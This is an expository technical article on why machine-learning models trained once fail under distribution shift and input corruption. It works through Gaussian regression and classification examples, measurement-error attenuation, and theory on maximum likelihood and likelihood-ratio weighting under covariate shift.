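# Why models trained once on a fixed input distribution fail on shifted and corrupted inputs, and what adaptation can repair

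## Training once and predicting under changed conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later applied to. Developers train most models once on a large set of labelled examples, then freeze them and use the same function for every later input. When those inputs come from different conditions than the training data, the model often becomes less accurate, and its confidence scores can stop matching how often it is right.

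Suppose developers train a classifier on clear photographs and then run it on a phone with a small sensor, in a dim room. The pictures come out grainy. *SNIC* (2025), a paper on simulating camera noise, traces the grain to the random arrival of photons and to the circuits that read out, amplify and digitise the signal. The grain doesn't change what a picture shows, but the classifier makes more mistakes. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained classifiers on clean and noisy versions of photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. They made the noisy versions by adding Gaussian noise, a common stand-in for a sensor's readout and thermal noise. One classifier named the right class for 79.15% of the clean pictures and 62.21% of the noisy ones. Another, almost as good on clean pictures at 78.42%, fell to 30.50%.

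Adding noise to images only imitates the effects of a bad camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested models on images taken with a real camera. They displayed images on a screen in a dark room and photographed them under different lighting, shutter speeds, apertures and ISO values (the sensor's sensitivity to light, which tends to add noise when raised). ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 86.3% on the originals and averaged 50.2% across the manual camera settings. Some of a drop like this may come from the rephotographing method. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) examined a successor benchmark that uses printed pictures. With the same camera, lights and automatic exposure, printing the pictures larger and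 zooming in raised average accuracy from 53.89% to 87.61%. They used only 20 pictures, but a gap of more than 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Accuracy may fall because the function cannot change when the camera does. The training pictures may also have contained too little noise, or the model family may lack any function that does well on both kinds of picture. Or the noise may have erased whatever distinguished the cat from a dog, in which case no adjustment to the model can recover it. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and we need some definitions to tell them apart.

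### Risk and the i.i.d. assumption

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $p(x,y)$ for the joint distribution that produces them. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ scores how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the truth is $y$. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss,

$$R_p(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody has the whole distribution. As the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, practitioners therefore minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

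$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Choosing the function with the lowest such average is empirical risk minimisation.

Inferring the expectation from the average assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same $p$ and no example carries information about another. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that, under this assumption, empirical risk converges to true risk as the sample grows. For a function chosen before anyone looks at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the error rate measured on $n$ test examples differs from the risk by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For 50,000 photographs and a margin of one percentage point, that probability is less than one in ten thousand. Training is harder to analyze because the procedure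 picks the function after seeing the data and may pick one that fits them by luck. The gap between empirical and true risk then has to be small for every function in the family at once, which holds if the family is not too rich for the number of examples.

All of this applies only to $R_p$, where $p$ is the distribution that supplied the data. A clean-image accuracy of 79.15% is a good estimate of accuracy on new photographs of the same kind, but it does not bound the error under a different distribution. The fall to 62.21% is therefore consistent with the theory.

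### Source, target and environment

The training data are drawn from the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$, and the data the model is used on are drawn from the target distribution $p_T(x,y)$. In general, the label is random given the input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls this stochastic labelling, in contrast to the simpler assumption that the label is a function of the input, $y=f(x)$. Noisy inputs need the general version because the same very grainy picture could have come from a photo of a cat or a dog.

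An environment is a set of conditions that fixes one distribution of inputs and labels, such as a hospital with its patients and scanner, or a camera at one noise level. Environments can be fine-grained. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) models sensor noise as Gaussian with a variance that depends on pixel brightness, and the parameters must be calibrated separately for each ISO level and colour channel. A phone therefore enters a new environment when it raises its ISO at dusk.

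A static predictor is a function $f(x)$ that maps one input to a prediction and, once trained, stays the same in every environment. An adaptive predictor also depends on other data from the environment where it is used. Its simplest form is $f(x,S)$, where the context set $S$ contains other unlabelled inputs from the same environment as $x$.

A model with frozen weights can still adapt its predictions to a new environment, so "frozen weights" does not mean the same as "static". Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, give the example of diagnosing disease from magnetic resonance images, which look somewhat different from one scanner brand to the next. In their model, one network compresses a context set, here other images from the same hospital, into a summary vector that does not depend on their order. A second network takes the new image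 and that summary as input. Training fits both networks on data from several environments, and their weights then stay fixed. The same image can still receive a different diagnosis at another hospital, because the other images there produce a different summary.

The idea of predicting labels with the help of an unlabelled sample from the test distribution is older than this architecture. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) proposed it on the hypothesis that the distribution of inputs carries information about the task. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) connects it to in-context learning, the ability of large language models to adjust to material in the prompt. Their method feeds the model unlabelled examples as they arrive. Test-time adaptation is another way to build an adaptive predictor, but it usually changes the weights during use.

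A static predictor can also get information about its environment from a single input. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that a simple linear classifier, using the output of frozen image networks, identified the ISO, shutter speed and aperture of a single picture well above chance on Baek and colleagues' photographs. The paper attributes this partly to the dataset's very wide range of settings. Still, if one picture shows that the sensor is noisy, a static function can in principle treat grainy pictures differently from clean ones, provided it learned to do so in training. A context set adds information about the environment only when the single input leaves it uncertain.

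### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y),$$

and the usual names for kinds of shift refer to these factors.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. The inputs look different, but a cat should still be labeled "cat".

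Under label shift, by contrast, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x\mid y)$ does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate it with medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak makes a disease more common without changing how often it causes a cough. Suppose 90% of people with the disease cough, and 10% of people without it do. If 10% of patients have the disease, half of those who cough have it. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with the disease to 50%, then 90% of those who cough have it. A static predictor trained before the outbreak still gives coughing patients a 50% chance of having the disease, which is now wrong even though $p(x\mid y)$ has not changed.

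In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes because the meaning of the label changes. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drinks, so a model that learns the right name in one state can be wrong in another.

Predicting well after a shift requires assuming some limits on how the distribution can change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case in which the images stay the same but every cat is now labeled "dog" and every dog "cat". Without the new labels, this case is indistinguishable from no change.

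Less contrived cases have the same difficulty. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of predicting an outcome from a sensor reading $z$. At the source, the outcome has mean 0 and variance 1, and the sensor adds independent noise of variance 1, so the readings have mean 0 and variance 2. At the target, the readings have mean 2 and the same variance. If the sensor works as before, the outcome's mean must have risen to 2, and the best prediction is $z/2+1$. If instead the covariate-shift assumption holds, the best prediction remains $z/2$ and the outcome's mean is only 1. At a reading of 2, the best prediction is therefore 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Both cases fit the target readings perfectly, so more unlabelled readings cannot show which is correct. Deciding between them requires knowledge of how the sensor works, or labels from the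 target.

### Corruption as a random map

A corruption is a random change to the input that doesn't change the true label. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists fifteen types for images, including shot noise (which comes from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (which can come from bit errors), motion blur and fog. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) uses the term attribute noise for correct labels on corrupted inputs, and notes that theorists have studied it much less than wrong labels on clean inputs.

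Formally, a corruption is a Markov kernel, which *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) defines as a function that takes each point to a probability distribution. For every clean input $x$, the kernel $K(\tilde x\mid x)$ gives the probability of observing $\tilde x$. Suppose that clean scenes and their labels still follow $p_S$, and that the noise depends on the scene but not separately on the label. Then

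$$p_T(y\mid\tilde x)=\sum_x p_S(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid\tilde x),\qquad p(x\mid\tilde x)\propto K(\tilde x\mid x)\,p_S(x).$$

The probability of a label given the observed picture $\tilde x$ is an average of the label's probability given each clean picture that could have produced $\tilde x$, weighted by how plausible that clean picture is. Covariate shift requires this average to equal $p_S(y\mid\tilde x)$, the label's probability if $\tilde x$ had been a clean picture, but the two generally differ.

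Suppose an input is a single pixel that is black or white with equal probability, and its label is its true colour. A faulty sensor then starts flipping the observed colour one time in five. Observed pixels are still half black and half white, so $p(x)$ has not changed, but the probability that a pixel observed as white is truly white has fallen from 1 to 0.8. This is the reverse of covariate shift, even though the true labels are the same as before. The best available rule is still to answer with the observed colour, but its error has risen from zero to 20%. No adaptation can lower that error, because the missing information is not in the data. A static predictor is now overconfident, since it still assigns its answers a probability of 1 when 0.8 would be correct.

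Baek and colleagues nonetheless describe the variations in their photographs as covariate shifts, a common usage in computer vision. This is defensible for a mildly grainy picture, because the object is still easy to see and a single conditional $p(y\mid x)$ can serve for both clean and grainy pictures. But they also report that some of their captures lost essential visual features. When a frame is almost black, the label probabilities move towards the overall class frequencies. If the few near-black photographs in the source data mostly show night skies, the source and target conditionals disagree. If the source data contain no such frame, they do not determine $p_S(y\mid x)$ there, and the covariate-shift assumption becomes a convention that cannot be tested against them.

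Only $p(y)$ is certain to stay the same under this kind of corruption. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) proposes the term measurement shift for changes in the measuring system, but only when restoring the features that the model computed on source data is enough to restore performance. This excludes the flipped pixel and any noise that destroys what the label depends on.

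### Random noise and adversaries

Corruption in this sense differs from an adversarial perturbation, a small change that someone designs to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the two side by side. Corruption robustness is an average over the corruptions $c$ that occur in practice, weighted by how often they occur:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

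Adversarial robustness is a worst case over all perturbations $\delta$ below some size $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b}\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

In high dimensions, a model's robustness to random noise can differ greatly from its robustness to adversarial perturbations, as a linear classifier shows. Its score changes only when the input moves along the direction of its weight vector. Gaussian noise spreads over all $n$ dimensions, so typically only about $1/\sqrt n$ of its length falls along that direction, whereas an adversary can put the whole perturbation there. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so an adversarial perturbation moves the score nearly 400 times as far as noise of the same overall size. Robustness to one therefore does not imply robustness to the other, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*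 (2019) cites earlier proofs that networks can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. What follows mainly concerns random corruption, such as the noise in a picture taken in a dim room, which does not depend on the classifier.

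## How input noise changes the best prediction: two worked examples

When a faulty sensor flips one pixel in five, the best prediction rule stays the same and only its error grows, but most noise also changes the best rule. Two examples with Gaussian noise show how, and they are simple enough to separate the loss that a better rule would avoid from the unavoidable loss.

### A regression with a noisy input

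Let the input $X$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome be $Y=X+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X$ and has mean 0 and variance 0.1. If the predictor is given $X$, its best prediction of $Y$ is $X$, and the mean squared error is 0.1, the variance of $\varepsilon$.

A sensor now adds independent Gaussian noise $U$ with mean 0 and variance $t$, so the predictor sees $W=X+U$ instead of $X$. The outcome does not change. A static predictor fitted on clean data still answers with the number it sees. It misses by $\varepsilon-U$, and its error is

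$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-W)^2]=0.1+t.$$

Suppose the predictor multiplies the reading by some coefficient $b$ instead. Its miss is $(1-b)X-bU+\varepsilon$, a sum of three independent parts, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-bW)^2]=(1-b)^2+b^2t+0.1.$$

Lowering $b$ from 1 lets less noise through but also discards some of the signal. The derivative, $-2(1-b)+2bt$, is zero at $b=1/(1+t)$. Putting this back in gives $(t^2+t)/(1+t)^2=t/(1+t)$ for the first two terms, and the error becomes

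$$0.1+\frac{t}{1+t}.$$

At $t=1$ the static predictor has an error of 1.1. This equals the variance of $Y$, which is the error from always predicting 0, so the static predictor does no better than one that ignores its input. Halving every reading lowers the error to 0.6.

Halving works because noise has usually inflated a large reading. A reading of 2 could come from a true value of 2 and no noise, or from a true value of 1 and noise of 1. True values near 0 are more common than true values near 2, and the average true value behind a reading of 2 is 1.

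### Avoidable loss and lost information

Write $R_t(f)$ for the risk of predictor $f$ at noise level $t$, and $R_t^*$ for the lowest risk any function of the noisy input can reach. If $f$ was the best predictor on clean data, its loss from the noise splits into

$$R_t(f)-R_0^*=\underbrace{R_t(f)-R_t^*}_{\text{avoidable}}+\underbrace{R_t^*-R_0^*}_{\text{lost information}}.$$

The avoidable part of $f$'s expected loss is its excess risk, which is its expected loss minus that of the best predictor for the noisy environment. In the regression example, the excess risk is $t-t/(1+t)=t^2/(1+t)$.

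| Noise variance $t$ | Error of the static predictor | Error of the best predictor | Lost information | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

Avoidable loss is a fraction $t/(1+t)$ of the increase. Under slight noise, nearly all the increase comes from lost information and changing the coefficient recovers almost none of it, but as the noise grows, nearly all of it becomes avoidable. The error from lost information can never exceed 1 here, because a predictor can always answer 0, whereas the static predictor's error grows without limit.

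A static predictor can also avoid this loss at a single noise level. If trained on inputs with noise of variance 1, it would learn the coefficient 1/2 and reach an error of 0.6, but its error on clean inputs would be 0.35 instead of 0.1. The loss comes from a mismatch between the noise in training and the noise in use. Removing it at every noise level requires knowing the current level, which a predictor may be able to estimate from many inputs from the same sensor.

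### Attenuation in the statistics of measurement error

Statisticians met the factor $1/(1+t)$ long before machine learning did. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in a short course on measurement error, call it the attenuation factor and write it for general variances as

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2},$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true input and $\sigma_u^2$ that of the noise. If the true slope is $\beta$, a regression on the noisy input estimates $\lambda\beta$. Their simulation is almost the example above: 50 points, a slope of 1, input and noise both of variance 1, and an outcome error of variance 1/9. Their formulas give a slope of 1/2 and a residual variance of $1/9+1/2$, or about 0.61.

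A regression on single, noisy blood pressure readings underestimates how strongly true blood pressure affects heart disease. The smaller slope is therefore a bias for an epidemiologist who wants to measure that effect. Someone who only wants to predict heart disease from such a reading should keep the smaller slope, provided that future readings are equally noisy.

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) examines the same effect in astronomy, where models infer the properties of stars from noisy spectra. Ting judges the predictions against the true values, and by that standard they are too low when the true value is high and too high when it is low. In the regression at $t=1$, inputs whose true value is 2 give readings that average 2, and halving the readings gives predictions that average 1. The static predictor has no such bias, but its mean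 squared error is nearly twice as large. An astronomer who studies the most extreme stars may reasonably care more about the bias, but shrinking the reading is right for a single prediction under squared error.

Neural networks learn the shrinkage too. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 examples of the relation $y=2x$, after adding noise to the inputs. He then measured the slope of the network's predictions on new noisy inputs against the true outcomes, where 1 would mean no shrinkage. The slope was about 0.5 when the signal and the noise had the same standard deviation. It was about 0.9 when the signal's standard deviation was three times that of the noise, and about 0.1 when it was 0.3 times. These values lie on the curve for linear regression. Penalising large weights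 did not change them, and in theory more data would not either, because the network had already learned the right rule for the noise in its training data.

Ting's remedy, LatentNN, reduces the bias by estimating the true inputs together with the network's weights. It works best when the measurement error is less than roughly half the spread of the signal. Such methods recover the relation between outcome and true input. However, as *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* states, knowing the noise distribution is enough to undo the bias but not to recreate the true values.

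The right amount of shrinkage also depends on how much the true values vary in the population. Carroll and Ruppert compare two nutrition studies that used the same food questionnaire, one of nurses in the Boston area and one with a national sample. The variance of the differences between measurements was 47 for the nurses and 45 for the national sample, which suggests equally noisy answers. The variance of the sums was 152 and 296. If these figures come from pairs of repeated answers with independent errors, the attenuation factor is $(152-47)/(152+47)=0.53$ for the nurses and $(296-45)/(296+45)=0.74$ for the national sample. People in the national sample differed more in what they ate, so a high answer there was more likely to reflect a high true value. The same questionnaire therefore needs a different coefficient for each population.

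Some input error calls for no shrinkage. In Berkson error, the true value equals the observed value plus independent noise, $X=W+U$, rather than the reverse. The National Cancer Institute gives the example of occupational studies that assign every worker the average exposure of their subgroup. When the observed value is 2, the true value averages 2, so the clean-data predictor remains the best one. Its error is again $0.1+t$, but here the whole increase comes from lost information. Choosing the coefficient therefore requires knowing how the noise arose, not only that its variance is 1.

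### A classifier that keeps its threshold and loses its calibration

Now let the label be one of two equally likely classes, $+$ and $-$. The input is normal with variance 1, and its mean is $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. Because the classes are equally common, the log-odds of $+$ are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

$$\log\frac{p(+\mid x)}{p(-\mid x)}=\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2}=2x.$$

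The best classifier predicts $+$ when $x>0$. An input from class $+$ lies above 0 with probability $\Phi(1)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so the accuracy is about 84%. The mean confidence, which is the average probability the classifier gives its own answer, is also 84%. The classifier is calibrated, so it is right on, for example, 90% of the inputs where its confidence is 90%.

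Noise of variance 3 raises the variance within each class from 1 to 4 and leaves the means unchanged. The same calculation now has 8 in the denominator instead of 2, so the correct log-odds are $w/2$. The static classifier still computes $2w$, four times the correct value. For a reading of 2, it gives a probability of 98% (log-odds of 4) when the correct probability is 73% (log-odds of 1).

| | Clean inputs | Noisy inputs, static classifier | Noisy inputs, correct log-odds |
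|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% | 69% |
| Mean confidence | 84% | 88% | 69% |
| Mean squared error of the probability | 0.112 | 0.242 | 0.199 |

Noise makes the static classifier less accurate but more confident. It pushes readings away from zero in both directions, so their average distance from the threshold grows from 1.17 to 1.79. The classifier's confidence increases with that distance, although much of the distance now comes from the noise.

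The threshold remains optimal because $2w$ and $w/2$ always have the same sign and so pick the same class. The fall in accuracy from 84% to $\Phi(1/2)$, about 69%, is therefore entirely due to lost information, and no adaptation could reverse it. When the loss depends on the predicted probabilities, wrong confidence also contributes. The mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, rises by 0.130, of which 0.087 comes from lost information and 0.043 from wrong confidence. Logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The static classifier's logarithmic loss is 0.93, compared with 0.69 for reporting 50% every time and 0.58 for using the correct log-odds.

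The best threshold stayed the same under noise only because the classes were equally common. If 90% of cases belong to class $+$, the log-odds gain a constant $\log 9\approx2.2$ that the noise does not shrink, so the best threshold moves from about $-1.1$ on clean inputs to $-4.4$ on noisy ones. A static classifier that keeps $-1.1$ falls from 93% accuracy to 82%, which is worse than the 90% it would get by always answering $+$. Moving the threshold recovers most of the lost accuracy, but only to just over 90%, barely more than the classifier would get by ignoring the input.

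The medical statisticians Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated the same mismatch in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. They fitted models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from one measurement, then applied them where the measurement was more or less precise. The calibration slope is the factor by which the predicted log-odds must be multiplied to fit the outcomes, and it is 1/4 in the example above. Extra random noise in the measurement when the models were applied brought the median slope to 0.38. It also raised the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.204 to 0.257, slightly worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone.

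When the measurements in use were more precise than those in training, the models ranked patients better, but their median calibration slope was about 3.1, meaning their predictions were too cautious. When the noise was the same in both settings, the slope was 1, however strong the noise. Luijken and colleagues conclude that miscalibration comes from the difference in measurement between settings, not from measurement error itself.

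### One noisy feature among two

With a single input and balanced classes, noise makes only the classifier's confidence wrong, but with two inputs it can also change which class is the better prediction. Suppose two features are independent with variance 1 within each class, and both have mean $+1$ in class $+$ and $-1$ in class $-$. The log-odds are $2x_1+2x_2$, so the decision boundary is the line $x_2=-x_1$.

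Noise of variance 3 now affects only the first feature. The correct log-odds become

$$\frac{w_1}{2}+2x_2,$$

and the best boundary is $x_2=-w_1/4$. It has rotated by about 31 degrees, because a unit of the noisy feature now carries a quarter as much evidence as a unit of the clean one. Take an input with $w_1=3$ and $x_2=-1$. The static classifier computes log-odds of $+4$ and answers $+$. The correct log-odds are $-0.5$, so $-$ is the better answer.

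On clean inputs the accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt2)$, about 92.1%. With the noise, the static classifier falls to $\Phi(2/\sqrt5)$, about 81.4%, while the rotated boundary reaches $\Phi(\sqrt{1.25})$, about 86.8%, which avoids about half of the loss. A classifier that used only the clean feature would score 84.1%, so the static classifier would be more accurate without the noisy feature.

Dividing the static classifier's log-odds by a single number cannot repair this, because it leaves the boundary where it was. The repair has to change the features' weights relative to each other. An image classifier might need a similar repair if noise hid fine texture but left large shapes visible.

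The matching result in regression is the attenuation matrix in Carroll and Ruppert's course, which shows that noise in one input also changes the best coefficient of a clean input correlated with it. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ are standard normal with correlation 0.5, and the outcome is $X+Z$ plus an independent error. If noise of variance 1 affects only $X$, the best coefficients move from 1 and 1 to 0.43 and 1.29. The coefficient of $Z$ rises because $Z$ carries some information about the value of $X$ that the noise hides. The correlation also makes the coefficient of the noisy input shrink more than it would if the inputs were uncorrelated, when it would be 0.5.

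### Which conclusions depend on the Gaussian assumptions

The static regression's error of $0.1+t$ holds for any noise distribution with mean 0 and variance $t$, provided the noise is independent of $X$ and $\varepsilon$. The best linear rule also keeps the coefficient $1/(1+t)$, because its derivation uses only variances. The claim that no curved rule does better relies on Gaussian assumptions. Ting, for example, drew his true inputs evenly from $-5$ to 5. When noise and signal have equal variance, the linear rule turns a reading of 12 into an estimate of 6, which is outside that range, while a curved rule can avoid such estimates.

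The gain from a curved rule can be modest. If $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $t=1$, the best prediction is $\tanh(w)$, which has an error of 0.55, compared with 0.6 for the linear rule. In general, the information lost in this regression is at most $t/(1+t)$, with equality in the Gaussian case. For other distributions with the same variances, the avoidable part of the loss is at least as large as in the Gaussian case.

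If the relation between $X$ and $Y$ is curved, the best prediction averages the curve over the true inputs that could have produced the reading. In this case no single factor describes the change, and Ting notes that the attenuation in nonlinear models depends on the particular function.

In the classification example, the fourfold overstatement depends on the noise being Gaussian. Student's $t$ noise has heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common. A very distant reading is then mostly evidence of a large noise value, and the correct log-odds fall back towards zero as the reading grows, so dividing by a constant can no longer correct the model's confidence. The threshold at zero, however, remains optimal if the classes are equally common and differ only in their means, as long as the distribution within a class and the noise are both symmetric with a single peak.

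Besides Gaussian distributions, both examples rely on the earlier assumption that, given the true input, the noise does not depend on the label. Measurement-error statisticians call this nondifferential error. The assumption fails if a hospital uses faster, grainier scans for its sickest patients, because the grain itself then predicts illness. Carroll and Ruppert warn that nobody can test the assumption without data that also include the true input.

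## Formal conditions for a fixed predictor to succeed or fail

In both Gaussian examples, noise changed the probability of the outcome given the observed input, so the best prediction changed too. Under covariate shift that probability stays the same, so a single function is the best predictor in every environment. Whether training on source data finds this function depends on the model family, the amount of data and where the inputs lie.

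### When source data are enough

Maximum likelihood picks the parameters $\beta$ that make the observed labels most probable. For a model $f(y\mid x;\beta)$ it minimises the average of the loss $\ell(x,y,\beta)=-\log f(y\mid x;\beta)$ over the training examples, which amounts to least squares if the errors are Gaussian. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that this ordinary method, applied to source data alone, is minimax optimal up to a constant factor when the model is well-specified. In other words, no other method has a much smaller error in the worst case over the possible true parameters. With $n$ source examples, its excess risk on the target is of the order

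$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1})}{n}.$$

The two matrices are the Fisher information on the source and on the target,

$$\mathcal I_S=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_S}\big[\nabla^2\ell(x,y,\beta)\big],\qquad \mathcal I_T=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_T}\big[\nabla^2\ell(x,y,\beta)\big],$$

where the derivatives are with respect to $\beta$, at its true value, and the labels follow the true model. $\mathcal I_S$ measures how precisely the source data determine the parameters, because the covariance of the estimate is about $\mathcal I_S^{-1}/n$. $\mathcal I_T$ measures how much a wrong parameter costs on the target, where an error of $\delta$ in $\beta$ raises the expected loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top\mathcal I_T\delta$. Averaging this cost over the errors of the estimate gives half the trace above, divided by $n$.

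In a linear model with one input, $Y=\beta X+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal with variance 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(y-\beta x)^2$ and its second derivative in $\beta$ is $x^2$. If source inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, then $\mathcal I_S=1$. If target inputs have mean $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathcal I_T=\alpha^2+\sigma^2$, and the excess squared error after training on $n$ source examples is about $(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)/n$. Moving the mean from 0 to 3 while the variance stays at 1 multiplies this excess by ten, because an error in the slope changes predictions more far from zero. With 1,000 examples, the excess is only about 0.01, on top of an unavoidable error of 1. Very few source inputs lie near 3, but the true relationship is linear, so the slope estimated from the other inputs also applies there.

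With several uncorrelated inputs of mean zero, the trace is the sum of the ratios of target to source variance. An input with variance 0.01 in the source and 1 in the target contributes 100 to the sum, as much as 100 unshifted inputs. If an input never varies in the source, $\mathcal I_S$ has no inverse, and no amount of source data can determine its coefficient. A shift can increase the bound even in a direction that does not affect the label probabilities. In a logistic regression example from Ge and colleagues, the bound grows with the square of such a shift because the estimated effect in that direction is not exactly zero.

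The matching lower bound applies to every way of estimating the parameters from the source data, including methods that know the target's input distribution exactly. So in this setting, adapting to unlabelled target inputs can improve on the static predictor by at most a constant factor.

The result does require enough data. For linear regression with $d$ inputs, the proof needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $d$ when the shift is small and as $d^3$ when it is very large. With fewer examples, the target inputs can affect which estimate is best. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, assumed that the vector of coefficients has at most a known length $r$, and derived the estimator with the smallest worst-case error among those linear in the labels. When the source and target inputs vary along the same axes, it multiplies the least-squares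 coefficient on axis $i$ by

$$\max\big(0,\;1-\lambda/\sqrt{t_i}\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the target's mean squared input on that axis, and $\lambda$ depends on $r$, the noise and the sample size. Suppose there are two coefficients, each estimated with variance 1/3, and $r=1$. If $t_1=4$ and $t_2=1/4$, the formula keeps three quarters of the first coefficient and sets the second to zero. In an environment with the two values exchanged, it would do the opposite. With a hundred times as much data, it keeps over 98% of both coefficients wherever the model is used, so the advantage of knowing the target inputs almost disappears.

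Ge and colleagues argue that their setting is increasingly relevant because large models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified, but this flexibility also makes their other conditions harder to meet. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal I_S$ is invertible and that the training loss has a single minimum, and a large neural network generally satisfies neither condition. Many settings of its weights fit the source data equally well and can disagree on the target. Ge and colleagues leave open the case where these conditions don't hold.

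### When the model family is too narrow

A misspecified model has no parameter value that is right everywhere, so the best fit depends on where the inputs lie. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$ without noise, the model is a straight line, and the inputs are spread evenly over an interval.

| Interval of training inputs | Best line | Mean squared error on that interval | Mean squared error on $[1,2]$ |
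|---|---|---|---|
| $[0,1]$ | $x-1/6$ | 0.006 | 1.34 |
| $[1,2]$ | $3x-13/6$ | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| $[0,2]$ | $2x-2/3$ | 0.089 | 0.089 |

The line fitted on $[0,1]$ is accurate there, but its error is about 240 times larger on $[1,2]$. The relation between $x$ and $y$ is the same on both intervals, so this is pure covariate shift. More data from $[0,1]$ would not help, because the line is already the best one for that interval. Refitting the line for each environment would remove most of the error. A static predictor from a family that includes parabolas would make no error on either interval, so the failure comes from the narrow family combined with the shift.

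### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed a remedy that keeps the narrow family but fits it to the target. Each source example gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio of its input,

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},\qquad \hat\beta_w=\arg\min_\beta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,y_i,\beta).$$

Under covariate shift, the expected weighted loss on the source equals the expected loss on the target, provided that the source covers every region where the target has inputs. Suppose the source inputs are uniform on $[0,2]$ and the target inputs are uniform on $[1,2]$. The weight is then 2 on $[1,2]$ and 0 elsewhere, so the weighted fit ignores about half the source examples and approaches the best line for the target, $3x-13/6$. If the source inputs covered only $[0,1]$, weighting could not help, because no source examples would fall in the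 target region.

Weighting can increase the variance much more when the weights are very unequal. In the earlier well-specified regression with source inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, if the target has mean $\alpha$ and variance 1, the weight is $e^{\alpha x-\alpha^2/2}$. Ge and colleagues give Shimodaira's formula for the large-sample variance of the weighted estimate, and applying it to this case gives the second column below.

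| Target mean $\alpha$ | Excess squared error times $n$, unweighted | Excess squared error times $n$, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 186 |
| 3 | 10 | about 30,000 |

At $\alpha=3$ the weighted method needs about 3,000 times as many examples to do as well, because a few source inputs far from zero receive nearly all the weight. The weighted method can do even worse when the target is wider but not shifted. If the target inputs have mean 0 and variance 2, the weights have infinite variance, whereas the unweighted excess is $2/n$.

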